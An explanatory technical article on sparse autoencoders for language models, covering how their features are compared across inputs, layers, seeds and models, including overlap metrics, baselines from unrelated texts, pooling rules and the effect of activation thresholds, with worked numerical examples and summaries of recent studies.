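# Comparing sets of dictionary features across inputs, layers and models

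## Sparse autoencoders and what is compared

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to describe the internal state of a larger one. It takes the list of numbers that the larger network holds at some point in its computation and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary of thousands or even millions. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature. Many features have a plain meaning. For example, one activates on Arabic script and another on percent signs. If two prompts activate mostly the same features, the network may process them similarly, and if two networks yield the same features, they may have learned the same concepts. How far these conclusions hold depends on what "the same feature" means, and papers use the word "feature" for at least three different things.

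### Activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token, called the token's activation, from layer to layer. In Pythia-160M, a small open model common in this research, the vector has 768 numbers. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. SAEs also work on other vectors inside the network, such as the neuron values in a layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), the block that transforms each token's vector separately.

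These vectors are hard to read neuron by neuron because many neurons respond to unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) examined a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons and found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation for such "polysemantic" neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons. The features' directions then have to overlap, but the overlaps do little harm because few features are present on any one token.

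Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two features and two neurons, where each neuron responds to one feature. If the two feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and rotating them back loses nothing. Bricken and colleagues give another example, with a single on-off neuron and four equally likely patterns, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires on only one pattern, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on two, it can't distinguish between them, but the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, and this loss is what training minimises. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, accordingly treat superposition in large language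 models as a hypothesis. In all these cases, it makes sense to look for directions in activation space, which need not line up with any neuron.

### How an SAE rewrites an activation

Write *h* for the activation, *z* for the list of feature coefficients and *ĥ* for the reconstruction. The SAE has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

$$z=\sigma(W_{enc}\,h+b_{enc}),\qquad \hat h=W_{dec}\,z+b_{dec}$$

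Feature *i* has one row of the encoder matrix and one bias, which together set when it responds, and one column of the decoder matrix, its direction *dᵢ*, which it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its coefficient *zᵢ*. The function σ sets most coefficients to zero. In the original design, training minimises

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$$

that is, the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the coefficients (the L1 penalty), with λ fixing the exchange rate between them. A slower algorithm could search for the best *z* on every token. Bricken and colleagues preferred the one-step encoder partly because a stronger solver might recover features that the network itself, whose own layers are about as simple, has no means of reading.

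In a small example, three unit directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart: *d₁* = (1, 0), *d₂* = (−0.5, 0.87) and *d₃* = (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder rows equal these directions, there are no biases, and σ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. For *h* = (2, 0), the encoder computes 2, −1 and −1, ReLU leaves *z* = (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns exactly (2, 0). Shi and colleagues use this arrangement to show that three features can fit in two dimensions without error as long as only one is active. If all three are equally active, their sum is the zero vector, so no encoder can distinguish this case from one in which no features are active.

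With the L1 penalty added at λ = 0.4, the perfect reconstruction has a loss of 0 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.80. An encoder bias of −0.2 on each feature lowers the coefficient to 1.8 and raises the squared error to 0.04, but the loss falls to 0.04 + 0.72 = 0.76. The penalty therefore makes coefficients too small even when the SAE uses the right feature, an effect called shrinkage. Doubling the length of every decoder column and halving the coefficients would also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. To prevent this, SAE training normally holds decoder columns at length one.

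Three numbers describe a trained SAE. Its width is the number of features in the dictionary, here 3. Its L0 is the average number of features active on one token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures:

$$EV=1-\frac{\text{mean of }\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\text{mean of }\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

where *h̄* is the average activation. Suppose a third of the tokens have the activation 2*d₁*, a third 2*d₂* and a third 2*d₃*. The average is zero, each squared length is 4 and each squared error 0.04, so the SAE with biases has an L0 of 1 and an explained variance of 0.99. Real SAEs do worse with far more features.

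### Ways of keeping the code sparse

The L1 penalty is a proxy for the number of active features. Gradient descent cannot minimize that number itself because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Later designs target the number more directly.

A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest encoder outputs on each token and sets the rest to zero. There is no penalty to tune, but a simple token gets as many features as a complicated one. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) let the number vary by keeping the *n* × *k* largest outputs across a batch of *n* tokens. One of their SAEs used a single feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Because a token's features then depend on the other tokens in its batch, after training they replace the batch-wide selection with one fixed threshold, the average over many batches of the smallest output kept. A JumpReLU SAE learns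 a separate threshold for each feature. Outputs above the threshold pass unchanged, which avoids shrinkage, and those below become zero. It is trained with a penalty on L0 itself, using an approximate gradient.

An example with three features shows the effect of the rule alone. Their encoder outputs are 3.0, 1.2 and 0.3 on token A, and 0.8, 0.2 and −0.5 on token B.

| Rule | Active on A | Active on B |
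|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 |
| TopK, *k* = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| BatchTopK, *k* = 1, A and B in one batch | 1, 2 | none |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 0.5, 1.5 and 0.1 | 1, 3 | 1 |

In practice the rule also affects the weights learned in training, so SAEs with different rules differ in more than their cut-off. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained SAEs of width 16,384 on layer 7 of GPT-2, a small, older language model. With roughly 60 features active per token, explained variance was 0.833 for ReLU with an L1 penalty, 0.884 for JumpReLU, and 0.892 for both TopK and BatchTopK.

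### Why feature numbers mean nothing

If we swap features 1 and 3 in the three-feature SAE, moving each feature's encoder row, bias and decoder column together, the activation (2, 0) gives *z* = (0, 0, 1.8) instead of (1.8, 0, 0), but the reconstruction stays the same. This is true for every activation and every reordering of the features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) make this point in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* with a "shuffled" SAE, which has the same features and computes the same function as the original, although its weight matrices look quite different.

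The reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty are the same for every ordering of the features, so training doesn't favor putting a given concept at a given index. If two SAEs start from independent random weights, feature 12 in one is no more related to feature 12 in the other than to feature 3,407. Counting the features that two dictionaries share therefore requires a rule for pairing their entries. A shuffled copy of an SAE is a good test of such a rule. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, permuted the features of each SAE and rescaled them, lengthening a decoder column and shrinking its encoder row and bias to compensate, or the reverse. Every feature then adds exactly what it added before, so a sound comparison must show that the original and the copy are identical.

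### Active sets, firing sets and directions

Running one SAE over a corpus produces a table of coefficients, with a row for each token and a column for each feature. A row shows which features are active on one token, called the token's active set. "Active" most often means a coefficient above zero, though some studies use a higher threshold. To get the active set of a whole prompt, researchers have to pool the rows of its tokens. A column shows the tokens on which one feature is active, called the feature's firing set. Each feature also has a decoder direction, a vector in the network's activation space. It is stored in the SAE's weights, not in the table, so researchers can read it without running any text.

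Researchers call all three "features". "These prompts share 60% of their features" refers to active sets, "This feature detects French" refers to a firing set, and "72% of features recur in the second run" usually refers to directions. What a study compares determines which of the three it can use.

| Comparison | Usual object | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, one SAE | Active sets | Only a threshold and a pooling rule, since the numbering is shared |
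| Two layers of one model | Directions or firing sets | A pairing of features |
| Two seeds, one layer | Directions; sometimes firing sets or active sets as well | A pairing of features |
| Two models | Firing sets, or coefficients token by token | A common corpus and a pairing of features |

Comparing features across models is difficult because two separately trained networks have no common axes, even if their architectures are identical. The angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other is therefore meaningless as it stands. Bricken and colleagues instead described each feature by its coefficients on a fixed sample of text, which any two models can process, and correlated these coefficients across models.

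Two SAEs can agree on one object of comparison and differ on another. Suppose both have a dictionary with the directions *d₁* = (1, 0), *d₂* = (0, 1) and *d₃* = (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4), which equals both 3*d₁* + 4*d₂* and 5*d₃*. The first SAE has encoder rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with a bias of −10 on feature 3 that keeps it inactive here, so its active set is {1, 2}. The second has encoder rows (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) and no biases. Its encoder outputs are −1, −2 and 5, so its active set is {3}. Both SAEs reconstruct the activation perfectly from the same dictionary, but their active sets have no features in common.

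Conversely, two features with the same encoder row and bias have the same firing set even if their directions differ, because the decoder column doesn't affect when a feature fires. For example, if the column is (1, 0) in one decoder and (0.8, 0.6) in the other, the two columns have a cosine similarity of only 0.8.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a general version of the (3, 4) case. For some dictionaries, any continuous encoder that uses every feature has an alternative that reconstructs inputs equally well but activates different features on a non-negligible share of them. A dictionary avoids this problem if every small group of its directions is close to perpendicular, but *d₁*, *d₂* and *d₃* are not.

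The gap between direction similarity and active-set overlap is large in trained SAEs. Nelson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of width 4,096 on Pythia-160M from different seeds and paired the features by direction. The paired directions had an average cosine of 0.813, but the active sets had an average intersection over union (shared features divided by all features active in either) of 0.398. The encoder can cause part of this gap. On synthetic data, with a variant of TopK that allows negative coefficients, the cosine was 0.935 and the active-set overlap was 0.487. Replacing the encoder with a slower step-by-step solver, while keeping the same learned dictionaries, raised the overlap to 0.914. The solver did not produce a similar gain on Pythia, so the gap there seems to come at least partly from the dictionaries.

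Li built an extreme case with SAEs for vision models by making a copy that keeps every decoder direction but reassigns the encoder rows to different features. When features are paired by direction, the decoder directions in each pair have a cosine of exactly 1. But when Li removed the two features in each pair separately, the effects on the vision model's output were not closely similar for any pair. For this reason, *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve differential equations, reports both the agreement of directions and the correlation of activation patterns.

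### The model's features or the SAE's

When a researcher labels a feature "HTTP requests", the label might describe only one way of dividing up the model's activations, rather than the model itself, and another training run would divide them differently. Bricken and colleagues raised this question in 2023 and stayed formally agnostic, but many features recurred in a second model, which inclined them to think that features exist beyond any single network. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained from different random seeds learned considerably different features, and they regard an SAE's features as a useful decomposition rather than an inventory of what the model uses.

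To remove a feature, one subtracts its coefficient times its direction from the activation at every token, then runs the later layers on the result. Li points out that carrying such an edit over to another SAE assumes that the feature belongs to the network and not to one SAE training run. Claims that two models share a concept make the same assumption about each model.

Nelson and colleagues argue that if a model has one true mechanism and two SAEs yield different candidates for it, the candidates cannot both be right. This argument depends on the assumption that there is only one true mechanism. The vector (3, 4) equals both 3*d₁* + 4*d₂* and 5*d₃*, so reconstruction scores cannot show which decomposition is right. The way later layers use the vector could show this, but finding that out requires an intervention. Barez and colleagues recommend removing a feature to see whether its concept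 disappears from the output, activating it alone to see whether the concept appears, and checking whether anything unrelated changes.

Agreement between runs is also inconclusive. A feature that really belongs to the model should reappear when the SAE is retrained, but an artefact of the method may reappear too, because two runs with the same architecture, data and sparsity rule can share the same mistakes.

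## Overlap between the features active on two inputs

Sets of active features are easiest to compare when both inputs go through the same SAE, because no features have to be matched between dictionaries. The overlap score is harder to interpret than to compute, because it also depends on factors unrelated to what the inputs have in common, such as the sizes of the sets and the lengths of the texts.

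### Four scores for one pair of sets

Suppose features 2, 5, 9 and 14 are active on "shovel" (set *A*), and features 2, 5, 9, 20, 31 and 40 on "yellow shovel" (set *B*). The sets share three features, and seven features are in at least one of them.

| Score | Shared features divided by | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | Features in either set | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| Recall, with *A* as the reference | Features in *A* | 3/4 = 0.75 |
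| Precision, with *A* as the reference | Features in *B* | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Overlap coefficient | Features in the smaller set | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Recall is the share of the reference set that also appears in the other set, so one minus recall is the share missing from it. Making *B* the reference swaps precision and recall. The overlap coefficient equals the larger of precision and recall, and the Jaccard index *J* is at most the smaller, because 1/*J* = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1.

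"The prompts share 60% of their features" is ambiguous because the 60% could be a fraction of each set or a Jaccard index. Two sets of 100 features with 60 in common have a precision and recall of 0.60 but a Jaccard index of 60/140, or 0.43. If two sets of equal size have a Jaccard index of *J*, each shares 2*J*/(1 + *J*) of its features with the other, so an index of 0.50 means that two thirds of each set's features are shared.

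Unequal sizes put a ceiling on the Jaccard index. The intersection can't be larger than the smaller set and the union can't be smaller than the larger one, so

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}\le\frac{\min(|A|,|B|)}{\max(|A|,|B|)}$$

The Jaccard index of a 50-feature set and a 200-feature set cannot exceed 0.25, even if the larger set contains all of the smaller. This ceiling hardly matters for a TopK SAE, which activates about the same number of features on every token. But a BatchTopK SAE can activate one feature on one token and 80 on another, and the index for those two tokens cannot exceed 1/80. The overlap coefficient has no such ceiling, but it can overstate similarity, because a set with one feature scores 1 whenever the other set also contains that feature. It helps to report the set sizes along with the score.

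### What unrelated inputs score

Some overlap is luck. Take two random sets of *k* features from a dictionary of *F*. Each feature in one set has a probability of *k*/*F* of being in the other, so the sets share *k*²/*F* features on average and their union has about 2*k* − *k*²/*F*. Dividing gives

$$J\approx\frac{k}{2F-k}\approx\frac{k}{2F}$$

when *k* is much smaller than *F*. For sets of 32 features, *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) gives a random level of about 0.001, against scores of about 0.6 between different language models.

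Real texts score far above this level even when they are unrelated. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, ran sentences through Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, using SAEs with 16,384 features. At layer 31, about 22 features were active on a text's last token, so the formula gives 22/32,768, or 0.0007. But English sentences and unrelated Russian ones had an average Jaccard index of 0.13 across the model's layers, almost 200 times as high.

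The formula fails because it treats all features as equally likely to fire. If feature *i* fires on a share *pᵢ* of inputs, independently from one input to the next, the expected score for two unrelated inputs is roughly

$$J_0\approx\frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{2\sum_i p_i-\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Rare features add almost nothing to the score because their firing rates are squared. Suppose 5 of the 22 active features fire on every input and the other 17 are drawn at random from the rest of the dictionary. The five add 5 to the sum of squares and the rest of the dictionary adds less than 0.02, so the score is 5.02/(44 − 5.02), or 0.13. Forty-five features that each fire on a third of inputs, plus seven random ones, would give the same score.

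Frequent features also inflate recall. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that a feature active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. In TopK SAEs of width 3,072 on GPT-2, the probability was 0.998 for features that fire at least half the time and 0.650 for features that fire between 0.5% and 5% of the time. The lower figure is more informative, because a feature that fires at least half the time would often be active on an unrelated text too.

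Unrelated inputs are therefore a better control than random sets, provided they resemble the real comparison in other respects. Karne gave each sentence an unrelated partner in the same language and script, within three words of its length. The choice of control can change the conclusion, as Karne found in *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), an earlier study of 30 sentences and their paraphrases. Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed mapping converts one into the other without changing a word. The same sentence in the two scripts scored 0.50 in the smallest Gemma 3 model (270 million parameters) and 0.65 in the largest (27 billion). The score for unrelated sentences in the two scripts fell from about 0.42 to 0.21, so the margin over the control grew much more than the raw score did, from 0.08 to 0.44.

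The language of the control also affects the score. Averaged over the five models in that study, pairs of unrelated sentences scored 0.28 when both were in Serbian but in different scripts, and 0.19 when one was in Serbian and the other in English.

### From tokens to whole texts

The simplest way to pool the active sets of a text's tokens is to use only the last token. Its activation can draw on everything before it, but may not retain all of that information. If both texts end in a full stop, features for full stops count towards the overlap even if the texts are unrelated.

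Taking the union of active features over all tokens avoids relying on one position, but the sets grow with the length of the text. Suppose every feature fires on 1% of tokens, independently. The probability that a feature fires somewhere in *n* tokens is *p* = 1 − 0.99ⁿ, and two unrelated texts of that length have a Jaccard similarity of about *p*/(2 − *p*). This is 0.005 for one token, 0.05 for ten and 0.46 for a hundred.

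Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, warn that the union of the features active on a long text's tokens can approach the whole dictionary. They compared 30,000 snippets from a large text collection by matching tokens instead. For each token in one snippet, they found the token in the other that shared the most active features with it, averaged these counts, and then averaged the results for the two directions. This method grouped snippets about political conferences, and also encyclopedia entries that list the meanings of a name. In those entries, the strongest matches were between the names themselves, although every entry had a different name. Because the score is a count and not a ratio, it favors tokens with many active features.

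Another option is to average each feature's coefficients over tokens and keep only the features with the largest averages. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, kept the top 10 after removing very frequent features. All sets then have the same size, so unequal sizes no longer limit the maximum Jaccard index, but the scores are coarse. Replacing one of the ten features lowers the index from 1 to 0.82, and replacing five lowers it to 0.33. A feature that is strong on only one token of a long text may also miss the top 10.

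Studies disagree on the best rule. Shaheen and Mendelson got a more stable signal from averaging than from the final token. Karne found that only last-token sets cleanly separated related from unrelated texts. Maximum pooling pushed the scores close to 1, and mean pooling made them erratic from layer to layer. The two studies had different aims, since Shaheen and Mendelson wanted to recognise a whole domain and Karne compared versions of one sentence.

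The result also depends on whether pooling comes before or after the encoder. Coefficients are never negative, so averaging them after encoding and counting every positive result gives exactly the union of the active sets. Taking the maximum gives the same set. Karne's mean and maximum results differ, which suggests that the pooling there came before the encoder.

### Script, wording, language and meaning

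Karne's larger study separates several kinds of change that a simple comparison of translations would mix together. It uses 300 sentences from a translation benchmark, each in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, with paraphrases that native speakers checked and corrected. The table gives the average Jaccard index over all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B. The last column gives the equivalent number of shared features, assuming each set has 22.

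| What changes | Texts compared | Jaccard index | Shared, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | A Serbian sentence in Cyrillic and Latin letters | 0.73 | 19 |
| Wording | An English sentence and its paraphrase | 0.63 | 17 |
| Language | A sentence in Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 15 |
| Script, wording and language | An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 12 |
| All of these and the meaning | An English sentence and an unrelated Russian one | 0.13 | 5 |

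The last two rows are the most important. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share almost no surface form, but they have about seven more features in common than an unrelated pair. The score for the paraphrases peaks at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. Cyrillic text breaks into more tokens than the same text in Latin letters, but this difference explains only about 3% of the variation in the overlap between scripts.

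The order of the other rows is less certain. Karne measured the effect of script in Serbian and the effect of wording in English, so the gap between 0.73 and 0.63 might be partly due to the difference in language. Serbian and Russian are also closely related, and a more distant pair could well score below 0.50. The absolute values depend on the model and the SAE. On Llama 3.1 8B, with a different family of SAEs, the script score was 0.48 instead of 0.73, though the overall pattern was similar. On Gemma, SAEs 16 times as wide gave lower scores throughout.

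In 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team made a related measurement on whole paragraphs and their French and Chinese translations. For each layer, they computed the Jaccard index between the sets of features active anywhere in each version. As a control, they compared unrelated paragraphs in the same pair of languages. The first and last layers were highly language-specific, while the middle layers shared more features. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, and the difference was especially large for languages with different writing systems, such as English and Chinese.

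This measurement uses the union of features over tokens, so text length could affect the scores. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, later noticed that the scores did rise with length. The rise could come from spurious or irrelevant activations, or from the model building up a fuller representation as it reads. To separate the two, they compared only the first sentences of English and French paragraph pairs, and then only the last sentences. Last sentences are not longer on average than first sentences, so an artefact of length should affect both equally. The last sentences overlapped more than the first, whereas in unrelated paragraphs they overlapped less. Context therefore does seem to matter, although these informal results don't show how much of the original rise comes from context and how much from the growth of the union.

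Overlap can be much lower when the comparison includes only features useful for a particular task. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) compares the top 20 features of classifiers trained separately in English, German, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. The overlap between languages was often only about 0.06 to 0.26. Some of the difference might come from the classifiers, because if two features carry the same information, training can put the weight on either.

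### Texts from one domain

Shaheen and Mendelson measured the feature overlap between texts on the same general subject, such as sports or business news. They compared all pairs in a sample of 1,000 texts from one domain, using Gemma 2 2B and the averaged top features. The Jaccard index was low in the early layers, higher in the middle layers and lower again in the late layers, where the features depended more on the individual text.

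They point out that this does not show the shared features are specific to the domain, because features that respond to any English prose could produce the same curve. A better test is whether the features distinguish one domain from another. Shaheen and Mendelson recorded which top features occurred in a domain's texts, then scored new texts by how well they fitted this record. On average across 12 pairs of datasets, a random text from outside the domain scored as less typical than one from inside it 84% of the time. This rose to 92% when they recorded pairs of features from consecutive layers instead of single features. The comparison between domains shows that the active sets carry information about the domain, which the rise in the middle layers could not show on its own.

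### Do active sets behave like lists of concepts?

If each active feature stands for one concept in the input, "yellow shovel" should keep the features of "shovel" and add some for "yellow". Bolik and colleagues call this union consistency, and first checked whether an SAE can achieve it under ideal conditions. They made artificial activations by adding up known, nearly perpendicular directions, each present with a probability of 0.2, and trained ReLU SAEs on the sums. They then gave each SAE two directions separately and their sum, and compared the features active on the sum with the union of those active on each direction.

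With 10 to 100 directions in a 50-dimensional space, the Jaccard index, precision and recall were mostly between 0.8 and 1. When the SAE was too narrow, it missed expected features but activated few unexpected ones, so recall fell while precision stayed near 1. In a 1,000-dimensional space with up to 5,000 directions, very narrow SAEs scored poorly, and the scores rose sharply as the width approached the number of directions. Wide SAEs also scored well when the directions came from the dictionary of a real SAE.

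A TopK SAE cannot pass this test in general. If the two separate sets have *k* features each and share none, their union has 2*k*, but only *k* can be active on the sum, so recall is at most one half. For other designs, the experiment shows that the features active on the sum can match the union when the activation is a sum of independent, equally strong parts.

Bolik and colleagues then compared real models with human concepts, using data from classic psychology experiments that list members of categories such as birds and rate how typical each member is. They put each word into the sentence "This is a …", took the union of the active sets over the word's own tokens, and grouped the words by their Jaccard index. For comparison, they grouped the same words by the cosine similarity of the model's activations, without an SAE. The table gives the agreement with the human categories at the best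 layer, measured by adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance.

| Model | Activations, cosine | SAE sets, Jaccard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.471 | 0.379–0.463 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.488 | 0.391–0.470 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.438 | 0.367–0.466 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.441 | 0.357–0.461 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.397 | 0.271–0.444 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.304 | 0.217–0.218 |
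| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.429 | 0.295–0.297 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.311 | 0.289 |

In five of the eight models, no SAE did better than the activations it decomposes. In the three larger Gemma models, the best SAE did somewhat better, but it was picked from six for each model, which biases the comparison in favour of the SAEs.

Neither method reproduced human typicality ratings. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, but the correlation between such ratings and the overlap scores was close to zero for most categories. The overlap scores agreed much better with the cosine similarities at the same layer, so they seem to reflect distances in the model's activation space more than human judgments.

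### Nouns that lose their features

In the most direct test, Bolik and colleagues built 200 sequences in which a noun gains up to five compatible adjectives, one at a time. They compared the active features only on the noun's tokens and measured the share of the original features that disappeared, which is one minus recall. The loss was typically between 20% and 60%. It grew with the number of adjectives, although the first one usually caused the largest loss. In the deeper layers, a single adjective removed about half of the features.

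If as many new features appear as disappear, losses of 20% and 60% correspond to Jaccard indices of 0.67 and 0.25. Karne's English sentences and their Russian paraphrases had an average index of 0.39. The comparison is rough because the pooling rules and most of the SAEs differ, but adding a few adjectives to a noun can apparently reduce feature overlap more than translating a sentence does.

Some of the loss is to be expected. Some features active on "shovel" may represent its position in the sentence or the word before it, and these should change when "yellow" is inserted before "shovel". Inserting a word that doesn't change the noun's meaning would show how much of the loss comes from these features.

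Bolik and colleagues considered several other explanations, including interference between directions that are not perpendicular. In the three-feature SAE of the previous section, *d₁* = (1, 0) and *d₂* = (−0.5, 0.87). If the activation is *d₁* alone, the encoder output for feature 1 is 1. Adding 2*d₂* lowers that output to 0, so feature 1 is inactive even though *d₁* is still part of the sum.

To see whether interference could account for the real losses, they added random combinations of up to 2,000 decoder directions to the noun's activation. In some early and middle layers of the Gemma models, combinations with positive coefficients caused losses of a similar size. But the real losses tend to increase with depth, and the simulated ones did not follow that pattern. The other models lost many features under every kind of perturbation, even though their losses on real text resembled Gemma's.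 Each perturbation was also as large as the original activation, which may be a much bigger change than an adjective makes. Interference probably contributes, but this test gives little reason to think it is the main cause.

Another possible cause of the lost features is absorption, in which a general feature doesn't fire because a more specific one fires instead. For example, a "yellow shovel" feature might fire in place of a "shovel" feature. The Gemma SAEs use a nested "Matryoshka" training method that reduces absorption, so they should lose fewer features if absorption is the main cause. However, the features they lost followed broadly the same trends as in the other SAEs. This is evidence against absorption as the main cause, but it isn't decisive because the SAEs without nested training were for different language models.

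Weak activation explains more of the loss, at least in Gemma. Bolik and colleagues also ran each SAE on earlier layers. For the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost features had been active in those earlier layers. On the noun, about 80% of these previously active features had encoder outputs near zero, and few were clearly negative. Most had therefore dropped below the threshold without the rest of the activation strongly opposing them. Comparing active sets counts such a feature as completely lost, even if its output fell only slightly.

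In Mistral 7B, by contrast, nearly all of the previously active features had clearly negative outputs. Part of this difference may come from the definition of "near zero". For Gemma, an output counted as near zero if its absolute value was within the feature's learned threshold. For Mistral, the cutoff was 0.1, and because a ReLU feature is inactive only at zero or below, a lost feature's output had to fall between −0.1 and 0 to qualify. Weak activation also doesn't explain why the features were lost, since interference could have pushed their outputs down.

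Low overlap is therefore poor evidence that two inputs differ in meaning. A score is easier to interpret alongside a low reference score from unrelated texts and a high one from paraphrases or small edits, all measured with the same SAE and pooling rule. Karne's score of 0.39 for English and Russian, for example, is about halfway between the 0.13 for unrelated pairs and the 0.63 for English paraphrases.

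High overlap does not show which meaning two texts share, and the labels of the shared features are an unreliable guide to it. Karne selected features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and had automatically written labels describing a topic. At layer 53, these features failed to fire on 7.3% of the English paraphrases, 25.6% of the Serbian versions in Latin letters and 34.6% of those in Cyrillic. This selection favours English and Russian but neither Serbian script over the other, and the two Serbian versions differ only in their letters.

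Karne then checked 60 of the Serbian failures by hand. The label at least partly fitted the feature's strongest examples in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences. In the rest, the feature fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence without the concept. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on both versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands.

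## How the activation threshold changes overlap

Many of the features that nouns lost when adjectives were added had only fallen below the activation threshold. Researchers have some choice in where to set this threshold, and moving it can raise or lower an overlap score even when the model, the SAE and the texts stay the same.

### What counts as active

A feature usually counts as active if its coefficient is above zero. In a ReLU SAE, every positive encoder output meets this rule, however small. The rule is much stricter in a JumpReLU SAE, where an output must first exceed the feature's learned threshold. At layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B, Karne found learned thresholds between 201 and 5,198, so no feature there can have a coefficient between 0 and 201. The median active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold, and 11.6% of active features were within 10% of theirs. With about 22 active features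 per text, two or three could drop out after a small change. If they all did and nothing replaced them, the Jaccard index between the feature sets before and after the change would be 0.88.

In a TopK SAE, the threshold is the *k*th largest output, so it varies by token. Researchers can also apply their own threshold to the final coefficients, such as a fixed value or a fraction of the feature's maximum. Some SAEs allow negative coefficients, so overlap also depends on which signs count as active. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) computes firing-set overlap separately for nonzero, positive and negative coefficients.

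Suppose the encoder outputs on input A are 5 for feature *a*, 3 for *b*, 0.4 for *c* and 0.3 for *d*. On input B they are 4 for *a*, 2 for *b*, 0.5 for *e* and 0.05 for *c*. All other outputs are zero or negative.

| Rule | Active on A | Active on B | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above zero | *a, b, c, d* | *a, b, c, e* | 0.60 |
| Above 0.1 | *a, b, c, d* | *a, b, e* | 0.40 |
| Above 0.35 | *a, b, c* | *a, b, e* | 0.50 |
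| Above 1 | *a, b* | *a, b* | 1.00 |
| Top 3 | *a, b, c* | *a, b, e* | 0.50 |
| JumpReLU, thresholds 2, 2.5, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4 for *a* to *e* | *a, b, c* | *a, e* | 0.25 |
| At least 20% of own maximum, maxima 30, 8, 0.5, 2 and 2 | *b, c* | *b, e* | 0.33 |

The first four rows show that a stricter threshold can move the score either way. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 removes *c* from B but not from A, so the sets share one fewer feature, their union stays the same size, and the score falls. Raising it to 0.35 removes *d*, which only A had, so the union shrinks and the score rises. At 1, all the unshared features are gone and the score is perfect, but it is based on only two features. At 2.5, *b* drops out of B and the score halves. Above 5, both sets are empty and the index is 0/0, which is undefined.

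The last row leaves out *a*, the strongest feature on both inputs, because its coefficients of 5 and 4 are small next to its maximum of 30. Leaving it out is sensible if *a* means nothing at such low values, but we can't tell that from the coefficients alone.

### Replacing features in a TopK SAE

If a TopK SAE already has *k* active features, a new one has to displace an old one, as Bolik and colleagues point out. Suppose a second input replaces *r* of the *k* features active on the first. The two sets share *k* − *r* features, and their union has the original *k* plus the *r* newcomers:

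$$J=\frac{k-r}{k+r}$$

If a TopK SAE with *k* = 64 replaces 16 of its active features, the Jaccard index is 48/80, or 0.6. A JumpReLU SAE that gained the same 16 features could keep all 64 old ones, for an index of 64/80, or 0.8. The index would then fall by 0.4 from its maximum of 1 under TopK, twice the drop of 0.2 under JumpReLU.

A feature may be displaced even if its output hasn't fallen. Under the TopK rule, as Huang and colleagues write it, a feature is active exactly when its output exceeds the *k*th largest output among all the other features. In the top-3 row above, *c* is active on A with an output of 0.4. If an unrelated feature appeared on A with an output of 0.45, *c* would become inactive even though its output was still 0.4. This can't happen under ReLU or JumpReLU, because each feature's cut-off is independent of the other features.

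### Features near the cut-off

A feature's margin is the distance its encoder output must move, with all other outputs held fixed, before the feature enters or leaves the active set. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how often small changes cross this margin. An attribution graph estimates how a change in one feature affects the features of a later layer. The usual method assumes that the change does not alter which later features are active.

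To test the assumption, Li set one active feature to zero, ran the next part of the model, and compared the next layer's active SAE features with the original set. On five public pairs of TopK SAEs for small Pythia models, with *k* equal to 16 or 32, this changed the active set in 74% to 89% of cases. Reducing the feature's coefficient by a tenth changed it in 19% to 25% of cases. Replacing one of 16 active features lowers the Jaccard index from 1 to 15/17, or 0.88.

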